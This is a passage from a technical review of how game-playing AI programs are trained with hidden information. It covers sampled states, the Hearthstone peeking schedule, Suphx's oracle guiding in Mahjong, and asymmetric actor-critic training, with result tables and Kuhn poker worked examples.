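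- **Bias** is how strongly the game favours one player. More extreme bias helped averaging a little.
- **Disambiguation** is how quickly play reveals the hidden information. Averaging improved sharply as this approached its maximum, where the game becomes one of perfect information.

Trick-taking card games score well on these measures. In Skat, a German game for three players, and in Hearts, leaf correlation was between 0.8 and nearly 1, and every card played reveals some hidden information. From the artificial games, Long and colleagues estimated that averaging would lose only about 0.1 points per game to an equilibrium player, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1.

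The researchers also tested averaging directly in Skat. In 3,000 games whose outcome was still open with three tricks left, it scored 0.42 tournament points per deal lower than a near-equilibrium solution. Only about 15% of games are still open at that stage, so the loss over a typical tournament of 180 deals is about 11 points. The standard deviation of a tournament score from luck alone is 778 points. The test covers only the end of the game, where the researchers could compute the right answer.

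Kuhn poker is close to the opposite extreme. Its leaf correlation is 0.5, and its disambiguation is 0 because players show no cards before the showdown. In a game like this, averaging offers little protection against an opponent who can model it.

### Gathering and hiding information

In an imagined deal with all the cards face up, there is nothing left to find out, so giving up points for information looks like a waste. Schofield and Thielscher demonstrate this in *Lifting Model Sampling for General Game Playing to Incomplete-Information Models* with a small game about a bomb. A random process arms either the red or the blue wire. The agent may ask which one, and must then cut a wire. Cutting the right wire scores 100 points, or 90 if the agent asked, and cutting the wrong one scores nothing.

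Asking is worth 90, because the agent then always cuts the right wire. Waiting is worth 50. A program that samples complete games and finishes each one with random moves estimates that asking is worth 45 and waiting 50, so it never asks, and it then cuts a wire at random.

A reversed version of the game tests concealment. The player who arms the bomb can either tell the opponent which wire to cut or lose 20 points to keep it secret. Telling is worth 20 points and hiding is worth 40. The sampling program estimates hiding correctly but puts telling at 60, because its simulated opponent cuts at random even after being told the answer. Schofield and Thielscher corrected the errors in both games by simulating players who see only what the rules allow. Their program put asking at 90 in the original game and telling at 20 in the reversed one.

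The missing bluff in Kuhn poker is a failure of concealment too, since a bet after a check then gives the king away.

### Sampled states in newer programs

Current programs still fill the missing input with sampled states, but they combine the samples earlier in the calculation. *MAPLE* (Li, Guei and colleagues, 2026) tests this in Phantom Go and Dark Hex, board games in which players can't see the opponent's stones and a referee tells them only whether an attempted move is legal. The neural network evaluates complete boards, so during play it must be given guesses about where the hidden stones are.

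An earlier program searched each of five sampled boards separately and averaged the recommended moves. MAPLE instead runs one search and averages the network's evaluations of the sampled boards at every step, so it can't plan a different continuation for each board. It also trains a second network to pick sampled boards that resemble the true one. All versions played the same pool of opponents:

| Method | Phantom Go | Dark Hex |
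|---|---|---|
| Separate searches, averaged | 58.96% | 67.87% |
| One shared search, random boards | 76.90% | 60.80% |
| One shared search, selected boards | 88.45% | 82.20% |

The shared search alone was a large improvement in Phantom Go, but in Dark Hex it was slightly worse than averaging until the program also selected better boards. Li and colleagues suggest that the larger Dark Hex board allows many more possible positions, so the choice of samples matters more. With a network trained on five boards per move, MAPLE won 72.2% of its Phantom Go games when it sampled one board during play and 83.7% when it sampled five.

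Designers can also do the averaging before deployment. In *Efficiently Training Neural Networks for Imperfect Information Games by Sampling Information Sets*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2024) trained networks to predict the average value over the hidden states from only the player's own observations, so the networks lose no input when deployed. The difficulty is the computation needed to produce training examples. In Reconnaissance Blind Chess, a chess variant in which most of the opponent's moves are hidden, a single position can require thousands of evaluations by an ordinary chess engine.

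Bertram and colleagues fixed the total number of evaluations and varied how many to use on each position. In blind chess, with a million evaluations, using one state per position gave noisy targets, and using 1,000 left too few positions to learn from. About three states per position worked best, and a small number above one also did best in a similar test on poker hands. The network's target is still an average of evaluations made with full information, so it can learn the errors of strategy fusion along with the values.

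### Acting on an inferred hidden state

A program that infers the hidden state well may still act badly on it. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied language models playing repeated games with two actions per player against an opponent with a fixed, hidden strategy. They trained linear models to estimate that strategy from the language models' internal activity. Choosing the best reply to this estimate would have raised the payoff in about 95% of games. Writing the estimate into the prompt changed the language models' moves considerably but didn't consistently improve their results.

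*EpiAgent* (2026) describes a language-model agent that, at each turn, writes a guess about the opponent's private information and then chooses a move given that guess. Training alternates between the two steps in self-play. The planning step learns from the game's rewards, and the guessing step earns a reward when its guess makes the opponent's next observed behaviour more predictable. Training never uses the opponent's actual private information as a signal.

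This has the same formula as the belief-weighted average from earlier in the section, with one guess drawn per turn, but the moves for each guess are learned differently. The averaging Kuhn player learned its moves while seeing the true card. EpiAgent's planning step learns with the same fallible guesses it will have after deployment, so training can correct it if acting on a guess as though it were certain loses games.

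The researchers tested the agent on price bargaining and a modified Kuhn poker match of five hands. The private information to infer in the poker match was the opponent's assigned playing style, such as bluffing too often or folding too often, and not the opponent's card. They then replaced the agent's guesses with random ones or with the truth, without retraining it. The table shows its average reward against a language model that had no game training:

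| Opponent's type, as given to the planning step | Poker, moving second | Poker, moving first | Bargaining, buyer | Bargaining, seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.049 | 0.091 | 0.009 | 0.406 |
| Agent's own guess | 0.181 | 0.172 | 0.160 | 0.429 |
| Truth | 0.232 | 0.195 | 0.197 | 0.506 |

In three of the four settings, the agent's own guesses gave 72% to 80% of the improvement over random guessing that the true hidden information would have given. For the seller, they gave 23%. Without training the guessing step, the agent's poker reward when moving first, averaged over five opponents, fell from 0.091 to 0.031.

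The poker scores are partly due to weak opponents, since the untrained language models often made illegal moves, which ended the match. In matches without illegal moves, the agent still averaged a reward of 0.042 when moving second, compared with −0.026 for a model with the same amount of self-play training but no guessing step. These rewards depend on who won each five-hand match, so they don't measure how much an opponent who adapted to the agent could win from it.

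## Showing the learner more than its opponent: a Hearthstone experiment

The programs above fill in a missing input but leave the training opponents unchanged. In 2022, Xiao and colleagues at the Chinese technology company ByteDance changed the opponents instead. They trained a program for the card game Hearthstone that could see part of its opponent's deck, and they limited how much of the program's deck its training opponents could see.

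### The game and the honest program

In Hearthstone, each player picks a hero and builds a 30-card deck for it. On each turn, a player draws from the deck and spends a limited amount of mana to play cards. A player wins by reducing the other hero's health to zero. Neither player sees the other's deck or hand. The ByteDance simulator reproduced the game roughly as it stood in April 2015, with three heroes and more than 350 cards, about 270 of them available to any one hero.

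The program learned from scratch by self-play and did not search ahead. In 60% of training games its opponent was a copy of the current program, and in the rest it was an earlier version. Xiao and colleagues started from the method behind ByteRL, their group's winning entry in a 2022 competition in Legends of Code and Magic, a smaller card game designed for AI research. They improved this baseline in several steps until their best program trained without hidden information beat it in 73.6% of matches. They then tested whether using hidden information in training would make the program stronger.

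### What the program could see

The extra input listed the first n cards the opponent had chosen for its deck. The program had this list both while building its own deck and during the battle, so it could pick cards to counter the opponent's and plan its play around them. The opponent's hand stayed hidden.

A deck list reveals much less than a hand. If an opponent holds four cards drawn from a possible pool of 270, there are about 217 million possible hands, ignoring duplicates. Knowing all 30 cards in the deck cuts this to about 27,000, so the player still has to guess the opponent's hand.

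### The schedule

In self-play the opponent would normally peek as well, which produces opponent mismatch. Xiao and colleagues dealt with this through an information schedule, a rule that sets how much privileged information each player gets. Before each training game, the system does the following:

1. Draw two numbers, n₁ and n₂, each uniformly from 0 to 30.
2. Replace n₂ with the smaller of n₁ and n₂.
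3. Show the learner the first n₁ cards of the opponent's deck, and show the opponent the first n₂ cards of the learner's deck.
4. Play the game, and train only on the learner's side of it.

If the draws are 20 and 12, the learner sees 20 cards and the opponent sees 12. If they are 12 and 20, both see 12.

The rule ensures only that the learner never sees fewer cards than its opponent, although Xiao and colleagues conclude from it that the learner can always observe more. The two draws have 31 × 31 = 961 equally likely combinations. In 496 of them, or about 52%, the second number is at least as large as the first, and both players see the same number of cards. In the other 48%, the learner sees an average of 10.7 more cards than its opponent.

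The learner sees 15 cards on average. The opponent sees at least k cards only if both draws are k or more, which has probability ((31 − k)/31)². Summing this over k from 1 to 30 gives the opponent's average, 9455/961, or about 9.8 cards. The schedule therefore shows the opponent about a third fewer cards than it would see if both players received the same number.

| Cards the learner sees | Cards the opponent sees, on average | Chance that the opponent sees as many |
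|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 84% |
| 10 | 8.2 | 68% |
| 20 | 13.2 | 35% |
| 30 | 15 | 3% |

The opponent sees no hidden information in 61 of the 961 combinations, or about 6% of games. In 31 of those 61, the learner sees none either. In the other 30, or about 3% of training games, only the learner sees hidden information, yet nearly all the evaluation matches were of this kind.

Step 4 also matters because the opponent's moves come from the same network, which learned only from games in which nobody saw more than it did. When it plays as the less informed side, it therefore plays as if the other player has no extra information, a bit like a human who doesn't know that the program is looking at the deck.

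### How many blind opponents are enough?

Kuhn poker roughly shows how much a partial fix can help. Suppose the first player sees both cards and holds J against Q. Bluffing averages 0 against a blind equilibrium player, who can't see the J, but loses 2 against an opponent who can. Checking loses 1 against either. If the first player can't tell which kind of opponent it faces, and a fraction q of opponents are blind, a bluff averages −2(1 − q), which is better than checking only if q is above 1/2.

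With a single card to reveal, the ByteDance schedule would randomly show each player 0 or 1 cards. Whenever the learner sees the card, its opponent doesn't see it half the time, so bluffing and checking have the same expected value, and the learner has no reason to prefer the bluff that would win against honest players.

In Hearthstone the opponent usually sees some of the learner's deck, but a card it hasn't seen can still surprise it. The opponent sees the learner's first-chosen card in 94% of games, the tenth in 46%, and the last in 0.1%. The average over the whole deck is 33%, compared with 50% if both players always saw the same number of cards. Most cards can therefore still surprise the opponent in most training games, though less often than they could surprise an honest player, who never sees any of them. The learner could adapt by choosing its surprise cards last, which would not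 help it against honest players.

### Results against other programs

Xiao and colleagues trained every program for two days. To compare two programs, they played 2,500 matches for every pairing of the three heroes and each turn order, 45,000 in total. In each match, the peeking program saw the first n cards of its opponent's deck, with n again drawn uniformly from 0 to 30, while its opponent could not peek.

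| Opponent | Best honest program | Peeking program |
|---|---|---|
| Original baseline | 73.6% | 80.2% |
| Baseline, rewards no longer discounted, some random deck choices | 70.3% | 78.7% |
| The same, with less outdated training data | 61.7% | 70.1% |
| The same, with a better learning rule | 56.5% | 61.0% |
| Best honest program (separate network for each hero) | 50.0% | 55.5% |

Over 45,000 matches, chance could shift the win rate by about half a percentage point either way, so the 55.5% reflects a real difference between these two programs. Training each program again might still have given a different gap.

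Seeing an average of half the opponent's deck raised the win rate by only 5.5 points. Each of the four earlier engineering changes had added more, between 6.5 and 15.1 points over the version before. The largest gain came from changing how the program learned from past games. Another 10 points came from halving the number of machines that generated games, so that the network learned from more recent games.

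The comparisons with weaker programs are harder to interpret because the win rates don't give a consistent ranking. The version just before the best honest program beat the baseline 75.7% of the time, more than the best honest program did, but lost to the best honest program 56.5% of the time.

### Matches against a top player

In December 2022 the team invited a Hearthstone streamer who had once ranked in the top 10 in China and was then ranked between 60th and 70th. The player could practise without limit against a weaker program and was paid for each match, with five times as much for a win. The player didn't know that two different programs would take part.

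Each program played two best-of-five tournaments, in which a hero that had won a match could not play again. The honest program had trained for 23 days and the peeking program for 16.

| Program | First tournament | Second tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, 23 days | 3:0 | 3:0 |
| Peeking, 16 days | 3:1 | 3:2 |

The peeking program did worse, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to its shorter training. It once played a healing card at full health, a mistake they never saw from the program that didn't peek. But the sample is very small. Together the two programs won all four tournaments and lost only three matches, all of them played by the peeking program. Given those totals, if the programs were equally strong, the peeking program would take all three losses about one time in nine.

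One match suggests how the program may have used the deck list. The program's deck contained two copies of a healing card, Antique Healbot, which held off the streamer's Freeze Mage, a deck that relies on a burst of damage late in the game. The number of healing cards surprised the streamer. They may have been a deliberate counter, but one match can't rule out coincidence. Xiao and colleagues also do not state how many of the streamer's cards the program could see.

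### The comparison that is missing

The 5.5 points do not measure how much the schedule helped. Since a private look cannot hurt in a two-player zero-sum game, a well-trained peeking program ought to win at least half its matches whatever the training schedule. Testing whether unequal peeking helped would require another program, trained with both sides seeing the same number of cards and tested against the same honest opponent. The team did not report one. Their warning about equal peeking is sound, and the Kuhn poker figures support it, but nobody knows how many points the mismatch loses in Hearthstone.

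The closest thing to a test of giving both players hidden information during training comes from Jaipur, a two-player trading game. In *AI for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Cutajar (2025) trained agents that always knew the opponent's exact cards and score. This had little effect on their performance. But Jaipur has little hidden information, because players take their cards from an open market. An attentive player already knows most of the opponent's hand except the cards dealt at the start.

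The peeking Hearthstone program also kept its extra input in every evaluation, so the experiment addresses opponent mismatch but does not test input mismatch. A program could keep such an input in some real games, since many competitive card tournaments reveal deck lists (Rubin, 2026, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic*). But if both players reveal their lists, the learner should train against an opponent that sees its deck, and the unequal schedule would itself introduce a mismatch.

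### Could the program play without peeking?

The schedule includes games with n₁ = 0, which give the program some preparation for honest play. Empty lists therefore appear in the network's training, whereas the blank in the Kuhn poker example never appeared in that policy's training. In these games the opponent sees no hidden information either, so they are honest Hearthstone with neither mismatch.

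But only one in 31 of the peeking program's training games is honest, so its 16 days of training include about 12 hours of honest play, compared with 23 days for the honest program. Games with a few visible cards presumably help too, since most of the skills carry over. The network still has to learn to play with 31 different amounts of information at once. The team's results suggest that sharing one network between different situations weakens play, since giving each hero a separate network raised the win rate by 6.5 points.

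To make the decks more varied, the same team had the program pick its first few cards at random in some training games and switched this off for evaluation. Half of all decks had no random picks, as in evaluation, which is a far larger share than the empty list got. Giving the empty list a similar share would be an obvious change for designers who want a program that can play both ways.

The reported average isn't enough to answer the question, because so few matches had n = 0 that losing all of them would have lowered the peeking program's average by less than two points. The team probably had the data to check, though. About 1,450 of the 45,000 matches against the honest program should have been played with n = 0, enough to estimate the win rate in those matches to within about 2.6 points. A win rate near 50% would mean that the peeking program had learned to play as well as the honest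 one without seeing the hidden cards, and only a rate clearly above 50% would show that training with those cards had made a better honest player.

### Later work on deck lists and training opponents

No later study seems to have reused the schedule. *Learning in Games with Progressive Hiding* (Heymann and Lanctot, 2024) starts from a similar intuition, that beginners learn a card game faster with everyone's cards face up, but it introduces the information limits gradually as learning goes on.

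Rubin's program for Legends of Code and Magic uses deck information in a way that avoids input mismatch. Its network only ever sees its own player's cards. Knowledge about the opponent's deck enters during play, when the program averages over imagined decks and hands, much as GIB does in bridge. If the deck list is missing, the program can guess at it. Against ByteRL, it won:

- 50.5% of games when it treated every available card as equally likely
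- 56.6% when it guessed from the choices of another strong program
- 59.6% when it had the exact list

A sensible guess therefore gave two-thirds of the gain from knowing the deck. Rubin tested only the battle, with identical decks on both sides, so these figures exclude any benefit from building a deck to counter the opponent's.

ByteRL's later record is another reason for caution about the peeking program's 80.2% score against the baseline, which used ByteRL's method. ByteRL had won its competition by a wide margin, but *Learning to Beat ByteRL* (Haluška and Schmid, 2024) showed that it had large weaknesses that ordinary matches hadn't exposed. Haluška and Schmid trained a network to imitate ByteRL and then to beat it in the battle stage of Legends of Code and Magic. This attacker won 90.4% of matches with 32 fixed card pools to draft from but 54.2% with 1,024, so part of its success came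 from learning particular decks. Xiao and colleagues did not report training an attacker against either of their Hearthstone programs.

The more recent Hearthstone work gives its agent only the information a human player would have and concentrates on making the training opponents realistic. *Build, Don't Play* (Ma and Wang, 2026) describes an agent for Battlegrounds, an eight-player mode of the game, that climbed from a rating of 6,000 to about 15,000 on the live ladder. The agent's seven training opponents use boards drawn from statistics of top human players, which the system adjusts turn by turn to match the opponents the agent has met in live games.

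Ma and Wang trained two agents from the same starting point for the same length of time. The agent trained against adjusted opponents finished first in 27.2% of test games, compared with 20.9% for the other. On a harder test the figures were 13.5% and 10.3%. The test opponents were also adjusted to live games, which favours the agent that trained against similar ones, although the test used boards that never appeared in training. The average finishing place barely changed, from 2.74 to 2.65, and the agent trained against adjusted opponents reached the top four slightly less often.

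## Withdrawing the information gradually: oracle guiding in Mahjong

The Hearthstone program still saw part of its opponent's deck in nearly every evaluation match. Suphx, an earlier program from Microsoft Research Asia, had to play Mahjong against strangers online without seeing any hidden tiles. In *Suphx*, Li, Koyamada and colleagues (2020) describe training it first with every tile visible, then gradually removing its view of the hidden ones. They call this oracle guiding.

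### The game and the program

Suphx plays Japanese Mahjong, which has four players and 136 tiles, four each of 34 kinds. Each player starts a round with 13 private tiles. Players draw from a live wall of 70 tiles, and the remaining 14 form a dead wall that mostly stays out of play. Players take turns drawing and discarding, and the first to complete a hand wins the round. A player who discards the tile that completes someone else's hand loses points to that player, so every discard carries a risk. A game lasts about 8 to 12 rounds, and only the final ranking counts.

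On average, more than 10⁴⁸ hidden states are consistent with what a Mahjong player can see. Li and colleagues argue that this slows learning, because a learner can't easily tell whether a bad result came from a bad discard or from tiles it couldn't see.

Suphx began by imitating top human players on Tenhou, a Japanese online platform. After training on 15 million examples, its discard network matched the human choice 76.7% of the time. Reinforcement learning in self-play then improved that network. A separate reward prediction network estimated how much each round contributed to the final ranking.

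### From oracle to honest player

The oracle sees everything a normal player sees, plus the other three players' tiles and the tiles in the wall. Once all four hands are visible, the tiles in the wall can be worked out by elimination, so showing them adds information only if the input gives their order or separates the live wall from the dead one.

Training then runs in three stages:

1. Train the oracle by reinforcement learning with all its inputs.
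2. Multiply each privileged input by a random 0 or 1. The probability of a 1, written γ, starts at 1 and gradually falls to 0.
3. When γ reaches 0, the privileged inputs are all zeros and the network is an honest player. Continue training it.

Throughout, training changes the network to raise the quantity

L(θ) = average over s and a of [ π_θ(a | xₙ, δₜxₒ) / π_θ′(a | xₙ, δₜxₒ) × A(xₙ, δₜxₒ, a) ]

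- s is a game state and a is the action that the program took there.
- xₙ holds the ordinary inputs for that state, and xₒ the privileged ones.
- δₜ is the random mask of zeros and ones at training step t.
- θ stands for the network's current parameters, and θ′ for the older parameters that played the game.
- The fraction is the importance weight. It corrects for the age of the data by giving more weight to actions that the current policy chooses more often than the old one did.
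- A is the advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average result from that position.

In self-play, the opponents normally use the same network, so they lose access to the hidden tiles on the same schedule. By the last stage no player sees hidden tiles, which removes both input mismatch and opponent mismatch. The Hearthstone schedule never removed them, because it mixed different amounts of information until the end of training.

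However, the network rarely trains without any hidden information until very late, when γ is close to zero. The three opponents start a round with 39 tiles between them. If each tile counts as one input, then at γ = 0.1 the network still receives about four of them on average, and the mask hides all 39 less than 2% of the time. Even at γ = 0.01, at least one tile stays visible about a third of the time.

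### Keeping the training stable

Li and colleagues found that training after the withdrawal was unstable and brought no improvement until they made two changes. They cut the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the network, to a tenth of its value, and they rejected samples whose importance weight exceeded a threshold.

Very large weights arise when the current policy favours an action that the older one rarely chose. If the old policy discarded a tile with probability 0.01 and the current one would do so with probability 0.5, that sample gets a weight of 50, and the luck of a single round can dominate an update. The machines that played Suphx's training games fetched new parameters only about once every thousand training steps, so the two policies had time to diverge. A lower learning rate reduces the divergence, and the threshold removes the samples with the largest remaining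 weights.

### What oracle guiding added

Li and colleagues tested the effect of each part of their method by training three agents on 1.5 million games each. Training each agent took two days on 44 graphics processors. The first agent learned from round scores, the second added the reward predictor, and the third added oracle guiding as well. Each then played a million deals against three copies of a deliberately undertrained imitation network. The agent with the reward predictor played better than the basic agent, and the agent that also had oracle guiding played better still.

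With a million games, luck in the deal hardly matters. But a second training run of the same method could have turned out differently, and the experiment doesn't show by how much. The gain also includes any benefit from lowering the learning rate and rejecting samples, which might have helped the other agents too.

The experiment also gave every agent the same fixed amount of training. That is a suitable test of Li and colleagues' claim that oracle guiding speeds up learning, but it doesn't show whether the agent without oracle guiding would have caught up after more games. The undertrained opponents also limit the result, because they would not have adapted to any weakness that oracle guiding left behind.

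### The rank on Tenhou

Suphx played 5,760 games in Tenhou's expert room, the highest room open to programs. Tenhou measures long-term performance there by stable rank, in a unit called dan:

stable rank = (5 × first places + 2 × second places) / last places − 2

A player who finishes in every place equally often has a stable rank of 5.

| Player | Games | First place | Last place | Stable rank (dan) |
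|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakuuchi, an earlier program | 30,516 | 28.0% | 22.4% | 6.59 |
| NAGA, an earlier program | 9,649 | 25.6% | 21.1% | 6.64 |
| Top human players, combined | 8,031 | 28.0% | 20.5% | 7.46 |
| Suphx | 5,760 | 29.3% | 18.7% | 8.74 |

Suphx's stable rank of 8.74 dan on Tenhou was a landmark, but oracle guiding's contribution to it is unknown because Li and colleagues entered no version without oracle guiding. The Tenhou version also drew on imitation of top players, the reward predictor and hand-designed inputs that estimate which winning hands are within reach. It had trained on about 2.5 million games, a million more than the agents in the experiment. Even with a version for comparison, a small difference would have been hard to detect, since the standard error of Suphx's stable rank over 5,760 games is about 0.4 dan.

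### Can a policy get stuck near the oracle's way of playing?

Oracle guiding keeps the network's parameters, so skills that don't depend on the hidden tiles, such as building a valuable hand, can carry over. The network keeps learning from its own results as the hidden information is withdrawn, so it can stop making choices that no longer work.

But some honest play is hard to learn until the view is nearly gone. Suppose two players train in Kuhn poker under such a schedule, and each sees the other's card with probability γ. The second player holds J and can't see the opponent's card. The first player has checked, as it does with every card in one of Kuhn's equilibria, so it is equally likely to hold Q or K. It always calls a bet with K. With Q, it calls if it sees the J, and otherwise calls one time in three.

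- Checking loses 1.
- Bluffing loses 2 against K and an average of 2γ against Q, for an overall average loss of 1 + γ.

The bluff is worse than checking until γ reaches 0, when the two are equal. Even if Q always folded when it couldn't see the J, bluffing would beat checking only once γ fell below 1/3. Training therefore correctly discourages bluffing for most of the schedule, but the finished player, who can't see the opponent's card, needs to bluff one time in three in this seat. Never bluffing costs 1/9 per hand against an opponent who adapts.

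The changes that stabilized Suphx could make this harder to repair. A lower learning rate keeps the policy closer to where the withdrawal left it, and Suphx rejects the samples where the policy has moved furthest from its earlier behavior. But Suphx also adds a bonus for unpredictability, which grows whenever the policy becomes too predictable and keeps the network trying moves that the oracle had given up.

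Suphx's play doesn't settle the question. It was unusually good at defence, discarding another player's winning tile in 10.06% of rounds, compared with 11.42% for NAGA. It might have inherited this caution from the oracle, which sees every hand and so knows exactly which discards are safe. But Tenhou's formula also heavily penalizes last places, and in an example that Li and colleagues analyse, the agent with only the reward predictor also chose the safe discard. A better test would be to freeze the finished player and train an opponent to exploit it, then do the same with a player that never saw hidden tiles.

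Other researchers have designed ways to reduce a learner's reliance on its oracle. *Oracle-Guided Masked Contrastive Reinforcement Learning for Visuomotor Policies* (2025), which trains machines to act from camera images, penalizes the learner for departing from an oracle's choices and shrinks the penalty over time. *Some Supervision Required* (2022) has the learner decide when to follow an oracle, based on its own uncertainty, so the designers don't have to choose in advance when to withdraw the oracle. In that paper, the oracle can be any policy that does better than random, and it need not see hidden information.

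### Replacing the schedule

Li and colleagues also tried simple distillation from a fully trained oracle to the honest agent. This didn't work well, which they attribute to the oracle being far too strong for an honest player to imitate. In preliminary experiments, training both agents together while limiting the distance between them worked "quite well", though they give no figures. The limit presumably stops the oracle from developing a style that the honest agent can't imitate.

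Han, Kozuno and colleagues (2022), in *Variational oracle guiding for reinforcement learning*, use a similar limit inside a single program. One encoder, a network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers z, reads only what an honest player sees. A second encoder reads the hidden information. Each produces a probability distribution over z, and the rest of the program uses z to estimate the value of each action. Training raises

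average over z from q of [ log p(v | z) ] − β × D(q ‖ p)

Here q is the distribution from the oracle's encoder and p(z) is the one from the honest encoder. The first term rewards accurate predictions of the value v. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p, and β is its weight. β rises when the divergence is above a chosen target and falls when it is below. After deployment the program uses only the honest encoder.

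This approach has no set point in training at which the information is removed, because the penalty keeps the two encodings close throughout. Han and colleagues report robust performance on tasks from video games to Mahjong.

Fang, Zeng and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Mahjong with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared this method with others in a student project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They trained four agents with the same network design on records of expert human games, and tested them in 1,000 matches:

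| Training method | Highest score in the match | Positive score | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two encoders (Han and colleagues) | 37.1% | 35.3% | 1.48 |
| Gradual withdrawal, as in Suphx | 33.0% | 30.9% | −1.11 |
| Distillation from an oracle | 29.0% | 27.1% | −2.72 |
| No hidden information | 32.8% | 31.0% | 2.23 |

The percentages have a standard error of about 1.5 points and the payoffs have one of about 1.2, so gradual withdrawal was no better than training without hidden information. Distillation did worst, as Li and colleagues had also found. The two-encoder agent had the highest percentages but not the highest payoff. Fang and colleagues dismiss the payoffs as mostly luck, but the agent's lead in percentages is only about two standard errors. All four agents learned from stored games, so the comparison doesn't test whether an oracle speeds up self-play.

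*Privileged Information Dropout in Reinforcement Learning* (Kamienny, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2020) tested a schedule resembling the one in Suphx, and it did badly. The test used a small maze of three connected rooms in which the agent sees only the 5 × 5 squares around it. During training, the paper's own method uses the full map to set how much random noise to apply to each feature that the network extracts from its ordinary view. The policy never acts on the map directly, and the noise is turned off after training. Some methods with the same name instead blank out the extra inputs.

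They also tried raising the noise on a hand-set schedule over 3,000 of the 10,000 training episodes. This version performed poorly across starting positions and training runs. Only their method and an agent that always saw the full map consistently reached the goal from every starting position. The maze is far simpler than Mahjong and has no opponents, so the result mainly shows that a hand-set schedule can be fragile.

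### Programs that kept or dropped it

In *Enhanced DouDiZhu Card Game Strategy Using Oracle Guiding*, Luo, Tan and colleagues kept gradual withdrawal for DouDizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. They multiply the hidden cards by a number λ that falls steadily from 1 to 0, instead of using random zeros as Suphx did. As the formula is written, the network receives every hidden card until λ reaches 0. At λ = 0.1, for example, the cards are only smaller numbers, which the network could learn to scale back up. Like the Suphx team, they had to restrain the updates, and they limited how far each value estimate could move at once.

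After 30 days of training, their program beat DouZero, a leading DouDizhu program, by 0.104 (95% confidence interval ±0.041) on their performance measure. Based on separate tests, they attribute faster learning to oracle guiding, and better performance and stability to the limited updates.

Several Mahjong programs do not use oracle guiding. In *Building a 3-Player Mahjong AI using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao and Holden (2022) trained a program for the three-player game by imitation and then improved its discard network by reinforcement learning. The program's share of first places against very weak opponents rose from about 22% to more than 70%. Reinforcement learning can evidently improve play a lot without an oracle, at least against weak opponents.

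*Mahjax* (Nishimori, Okano and colleagues, 2026) presents a Mahjong simulator that runs up to 2 million steps per second on eight graphics processors. Their test agent first imitated a rule-based program and then learned by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying too far from the imitation. It achieved a better average ranking than three copies of the imitation agent. They trained it to test the simulator rather than to set a record, so the result is little evidence of how strong such a method can become. But faster simulators weaken the case for oracle guiding, since its main demonstrated benefit is learning from fewer games.

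### Withdrawing the critic's view

Designers can also withdraw hidden information from the critic. Fotias and Gaganis did this in *Closed-Loop CO2 Storage Control With History-Based Reinforcement Learning and Latent Model-Based Adaptation* (2026), for a program that controls the injection of carbon dioxide into underground rock. The actor always worked from current measurements at the wells. The critic also saw a simulated map of underground pressure and gas, and they blanked out the map's nonzero entries in stages of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. They emptied the store of past training data at each change so that the critic didn't learn from a mixture of stages.

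| What the controller used | Best test return | Final test return |
|---|---|---|
| Current well measurements, no hidden information | 18.816 | 18.345 |
| The same, with a critic that gradually lost its map | 19.619 | 18.948 |
| Current and past well measurements, no hidden information | 19.652 | 19.622 |
| Full map in the controller itself | 19.612 | 19.604 |

The critic's map helped a great deal at first. The controller trained with it had a best result matching that of the controller with the full map, but its performance dropped late in training. Its lead over the controller trained on current measurements alone was 0.80 in best return but 0.60 in final return. It trained with half as many simulator steps as that controller, which makes the early gain more impressive. But each result seems to come from a single training run, and the best return is the highest of 30 test episodes, so it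 is partly luck.

The actor's inputs never changed, so input mismatch in the policy can't explain the late drop. The drop more likely comes from the critic, which had to relearn its estimates from an empty store of data each time it lost part of the map. Fotias and Gaganis intended the withdrawal as a stress test. Designers don't need to withdraw a critic's information, because the critic isn't used after deployment.

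## Letting only the value estimate see the hidden information

In an asymmetric actor-critic, only the critic sees the hidden information. The actor receives only what it will receive in real play, while the critic also receives the opponent's cards or whatever else the simulator stores. Suphx instead gave the hidden tiles to the policy and then had to take them away.

The policy never receives the hidden cards as input, but they still influence the finished player because the critic's estimates determine which moves training makes more likely.

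### Why neither mismatch arises

The actor's inputs are the same in training and in play, so there is no input mismatch to fix with blanks or guesses. There is no opponent mismatch either, as long as no player in the training games uses information it would not have in play. Self-play meets this condition because the opponent is a copy of the actor, which cannot see what the critic sees.

Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker holds J and bluffs against Q. The first player can't see the J and folds two times in three, as an opponent would after deployment, so the learner can learn the bluff's true value. When both players saw both cards, every bluff lost and the learner stopped bluffing.

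The critic's estimates also avoid strategy fusion, even though the critic, like the bridge program GIB, evaluates complete deals. GIB evaluates each deal as if everyone played on with the cards face up. The critic learns from games between players who can't see each other's cards, so it estimates the average result when such players play out the deal. Its estimate for bluffing with J against Q is 0, whereas a face-up calculation gives −2.

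This depends on keeping the actor and critic separate. If the actor shares layers with a critic that reads the hidden cards, the actor has access to them too. Fan and Farina give their critic its own copy of the layers that read each player's observations. When they test their DouDizhu agent against another program, they also convert each position into a text description of what the player is allowed to know, so that the other program's data format can't reveal hidden cards to the agent.

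### The update rule

Training changes the actor's parameters in the direction that raises its average result J. Let h be a player's history, meaning everything the player has seen and done so far. For a policy π that chooses from h, the direction is the policy gradient, which adds up the following over all of the player's decisions:

∇J = average over h and a of [ Q(h, a) × ∇ log π(a | h) ]

- Q(h, a) is the average result when the player takes action a after history h and then continues with π.
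- ∇ log π(a | h) is the change in the parameters that makes a more likely after h.

Q(h, a) is already an average over the hidden cards. An asymmetric critic replaces it with Q(h, s, a), the average result when the true state is s. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, proved that this leaves the gradient the same on average. The argument goes as follows:

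1. The actor chooses from h alone, so its choice reveals nothing about s that h doesn't. Averaging over the belief b(s) therefore gives back the ordinary value: Σ over s of b(s) × Q(h, s, a) = Q(h, a).
2. The factor ∇ log π(a | h) is the same for every state in the information set, so it can move outside the average over s.
3. What remains is Q(h, a) × ∇ log π(a | h), the original expression.

Training doesn't require computing the belief, because after a given history each hidden hand turns up in the training games with exactly the probability the belief assigns to it. Averaging over many games therefore weights the hands correctly.

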